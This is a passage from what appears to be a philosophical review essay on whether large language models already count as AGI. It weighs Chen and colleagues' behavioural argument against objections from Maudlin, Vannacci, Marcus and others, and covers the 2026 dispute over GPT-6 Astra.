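- Superintelligence: a system can have general intelligence without exceeding people.

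They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

| Tier | What a system must show | Do current models meet it, in their view? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | They don't claim so, and few people meet it either |

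They conclude from this evidence that machines are intelligent, using inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the explanation that best accounts for everything observed. Like Turing, they point out that we judge other people's minds by behaviour, and they want us to judge machines the same way, growing more confident as the evidence accumulates.

The definition is ambiguous because "a human" could mean one person or humanity as a whole. No individual can do almost all the tasks that humanity can. Chen and colleagues apply the individual standard when they conclude that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do, too". That standard is reasonable, but a model could meet it and still lack an ability that nearly everyone has. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for storing new long-term memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. On Daily Nous, David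 Duffy compares such gaps to neurological conditions like Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and says that people with these conditions can still be generally intelligent. This is a good reply, though many of them couldn't hold down a job.

A bigger problem is that the tiers are ordered by difficulty for people, and the order may differ for machines. A person who wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can almost certainly point to the ear in a drawing of an animal, so the medal is evidence of many abilities that nobody has tested. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one contributor cites tests by the statistician Gary Smith. Models drew a possum quite well, but when Smith asked them to label its body parts, the labels generally pointed to the wrong places. Another contributor thought developers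 would probably fix this within one to three years.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts more failures of this kind, with superhuman ability and surprising errors sometimes occurring in the same field. If that is right, Chen and colleagues have to test everyday abilities directly instead of inferring them from medals.

### Five of the objections

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, each very briefly. They respond well to the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on new problems. In its simple form, this prediction has failed, because models have solved Olympiad problems, which are new every year. Chen and colleagues also complain about sceptics who respond to each success by predicting failure at something slightly harder.

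A subtler version of the objection distinguishes interpolation (working between known cases) from extrapolation (going beyond them). One contributor to Leiter Reports can imagine a model writing a Beatles song in the style of the composer Anton Webern, but not writing "Eleanor Rigby". Hardly any people could have written "Eleanor Rigby" either, so this standard belongs to the superhuman tier. Another contributor replies that a model's inputs can vary in so many ways that handling nearly any new one counts as extrapolation.

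It is more useful to ask how original the machines' solutions are. Researchers quoted in the same discussion, who had used AI on open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, said the right expert could easily have solved any that it answered. This suggests that the models of early 2026 mostly applied known techniques, though much human mathematics does too.

Other critics say that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence. But as Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous, their own definition refers to what humans can do, some of which involves movement, so they can't dismiss the demand for a body as bias towards humans.

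Will Conner, another reader, offers a better version of the objection, which is that a body matters because it lets a mind adapt to feedback from its surroundings, as Hawking's did. A machine without a body can meet this requirement at least in part. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra learnt ARC-AGI-3's games from the results of its own actions, though those games are much simpler than a kitchen or a street.

The reply about autonomy is weaker. Chen and colleagues concede that today's models don't form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when consulted. Conner thinks it plausible that a general intelligence must form new goals in new situations. A contributor to Leiter Reports adds that if the user decides what is worth doing, the user, not the tool, has the general intelligence.

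Much depends on which goals they mean. An employee told to reduce a warehouse's losses didn't choose that aim, but has to decide whether to look first at theft, damage or bad records. Choosing intermediate goals like these is clearly part of intelligence, and models already do some of it, but choosing one's ultimate aims seems closer to motivation than to ability. Another contributor suggests that models lack aims of their own because companies want predictable products. If so, a more autonomous model needn't be more intelligent.

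Models also state falsehoods confidently, a fault known as hallucination. Chen and colleagues answer that people have false memories and biases too. This shows that errors don't rule out intelligence, but people usually have some idea of what they don't know. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a reply in *Nature*. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describes an experiment in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently withheld judgment while the models answered confidently. Researchers can measure this overconfidence by checking whether the answers a system gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

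The last of the five objections is that children need far less material than a model to learn a language. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Their reply assumes that intelligence consists of the skills someone has. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, would regard the slower learner as less intelligent, at least at chess. Neither side has to be wrong about the facts, because they define intelligence differently.

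### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, writing on both Daily Nous and Leiter Reports, objects to the inference from behaviour to intelligence. A lookup table like Block's could do any typed task without intelligence, so behaviour can't define intelligence. Behaviour can still be evidence, but we should then consider everything we know about where it came from. Most people can recognise fruit in a grocery store at a glance. If they learnt that others had spent a long time making imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Maudlin thinks it is equally sound, and not biased, to be more suspicious of a machine than of a person who behaves the same way.

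Maudlin is right about this, but we should mainly be suspicious of a model's humanlike manner, not of work that people can check, such as a proof. He goes too far when he adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Vannacci (2026) argues in another *Nature* reply, *AI and the human mind*, that only the human mind is a black box. Nobody fully understands how it produces behaviour, and our concept of intelligence comes from it. Engineers know that a language model works by predicting tokens (words or pieces of words), and Vannacci thinks this explains its behaviour without reference to intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

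Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle, but his test seems to allow it only in machines that nobody understands, because if people understood a machine, its mechanism would always account for its behaviour. He also treats a mechanical explanation of behaviour as ruling out a mental one. A complete account of the nerve cells in a chess player's brain wouldn't show that she hadn't planned her moves. And knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't explain how it finds a proof. According to Leon Bergen, nobody has a detailed account of how these models' abilities emerged.

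Marcus and his co-authors rely more on evidence. They say developers train models on questions resembling the benchmarks, and that performance can fall after modest changes in conditions. They compare the models to pigeons that learnt to pick out photographs containing people, even in new pictures, without showing any flexible reasoning. They also argue that general intelligence should have had larger economic effects, and cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

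Some of their economic evidence dates from 2023, but newer results also show a large gap between benchmarks and paid work. The best system in the Remote Labor Index completed only about 16% of the freelance projects acceptably. Chen and colleagues can answer that profitability isn't intelligence, and that most people would also fail nearly all of those projects.

### What AGI is supposed to mean

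*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the comment, criticizes the comment's question more than its argument. Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same. According to the post, people needed the term "AGI" because marketing had stretched "AI" to cover all sorts of machine learning, and they often use "AGI" to mean superintelligence. The term may remind readers of C-3PO or Commander Data, although Chen and colleagues explicitly set superintelligence aside. The post also describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense but not another.

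The slip matters because the term is much of what makes the claim surprising. Far fewer philosophers would have objected if the comment had said only that language models can do a wide range of mental tasks as well as an ordinary person.

Marcus and his co-authors think people have weakened the term AGI rather than inflated it. They say it originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, including the autonomous pursuit of goals. They cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence, which supports the demand for flexibility but not for self-direction, because its agents earn rewards from their environment instead of choosing their own aims. The definition also sets no human-level threshold.

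A strict standard could also exclude people. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that if human intelligence consists mainly of brittle expertise in particular fields, a system of millions of specialised modules should count as AGI too. AGI would then include a collection of the kind of machines Nilsson hoped researchers would avoid.

Sceptics of Chen and colleagues can cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This does not mean they thought AGI was impossible or far away, since someone who expected a new method to produce it within five years could have given the same answer.

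The survey is still relevant. Most respondents doubted that larger models would be AGI, so they presumably didn't think the models of early 2025 already were, whatever they took the term to mean. They couldn't judge later models, and those models may not show whether their forecast was right. A contributor to Leiter Reports explains that developers now also have models practise on problems with checkable answers. If one of these models is AGI, people can still disagree about whether scaling up the approaches of 2025 produced it.

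### The dispute over Astra

The argument started again on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed it had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. According to Information Age, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also suggested it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

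Brockman pointed to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness. ARC Prize refused to call Astra AGI, but on OpenAI's launch page the foundation's Greg Kamradt called it the best model ARC Prize had ever tested and "a meaningful step change".

Marcus also refused to call Astra AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But he too thought well of the model. In the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes his early view that Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that he felt vindicated by its use of symbolic world models, which he had advocated for nearly a decade. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for the games, which it used to record objects, coordinates and rules and to plan its moves. This is good evidence against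 another of the ten objections, that language models have no model of the world, at least for worlds as simple as these games.

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write the ten-ability definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, but has since turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. Scoring Astra on the 2025 definition would give Marcus and Huang a specific result to debate.

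Information Age also interviewed Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney. She doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. If she is right about the definitions, she can conclude only that nobody has shown Astra to be AGI.

Both sides also question each other's motives. In a UC San Diego lecture abstract, Chen attributes the denial of AGI partly to emotional and commercial causes. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. These motives justify checking each side's evidence carefully, but they don't show who is right.

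### Disagreements about facts and about words

One way to test whether these disagreements are about facts is to describe what a system can and can't do without using the words "intelligence" or "AGI", and see whether the two sides still disagree.

| Question | Type | How to make progress |
|---|---|---|
| Can Astra do every mental task that an eight-year-old can? | Fact | Give both the same tasks |
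| Do models know when they are likely to be wrong? | Fact | Compare their confidence with their results |
| Do their skills carry over to unfamiliar problems? | Fact | Test them on new, secret problems |
| Does physical skill count as a cognitive ability? | Meaning | State it in the definition |
| Must a general intelligence choose its own aims? | Meaning | State it in the definition |
| Does it matter how a system gets its answers? | Both | Study the mechanism, then say which mechanisms count |

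Walsh told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This can be tested, but confirming it wouldn't end the disagreement. Walsh measures Astra against all human cognitive abilities, so even a few such failures would count against it. Chen and colleagues could accept the same failures and still call Astra AGI, because they don't require universality. They do require success at "almost all" tasks, so enough failures should change their minds, but they don't say how many.

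People also need to agree on which system they are judging. A contributor to Leiter Reports asks what "it" refers to when we ask whether it is intelligent, since companies decide where one model ends and the next begins. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores show that the choice of system matters in practice, so a claim about Astra should specify its memory and tools.

Questions about mechanism can also lead to testable predictions. The blog's host, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter, says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The models learn from written opinions, which sometimes leave out the political or economic considerations that moved the judges. If he is right, models trained on text should do worst where people don't write down their real reasons. Researchers can test that without agreeing on what intelligence is.
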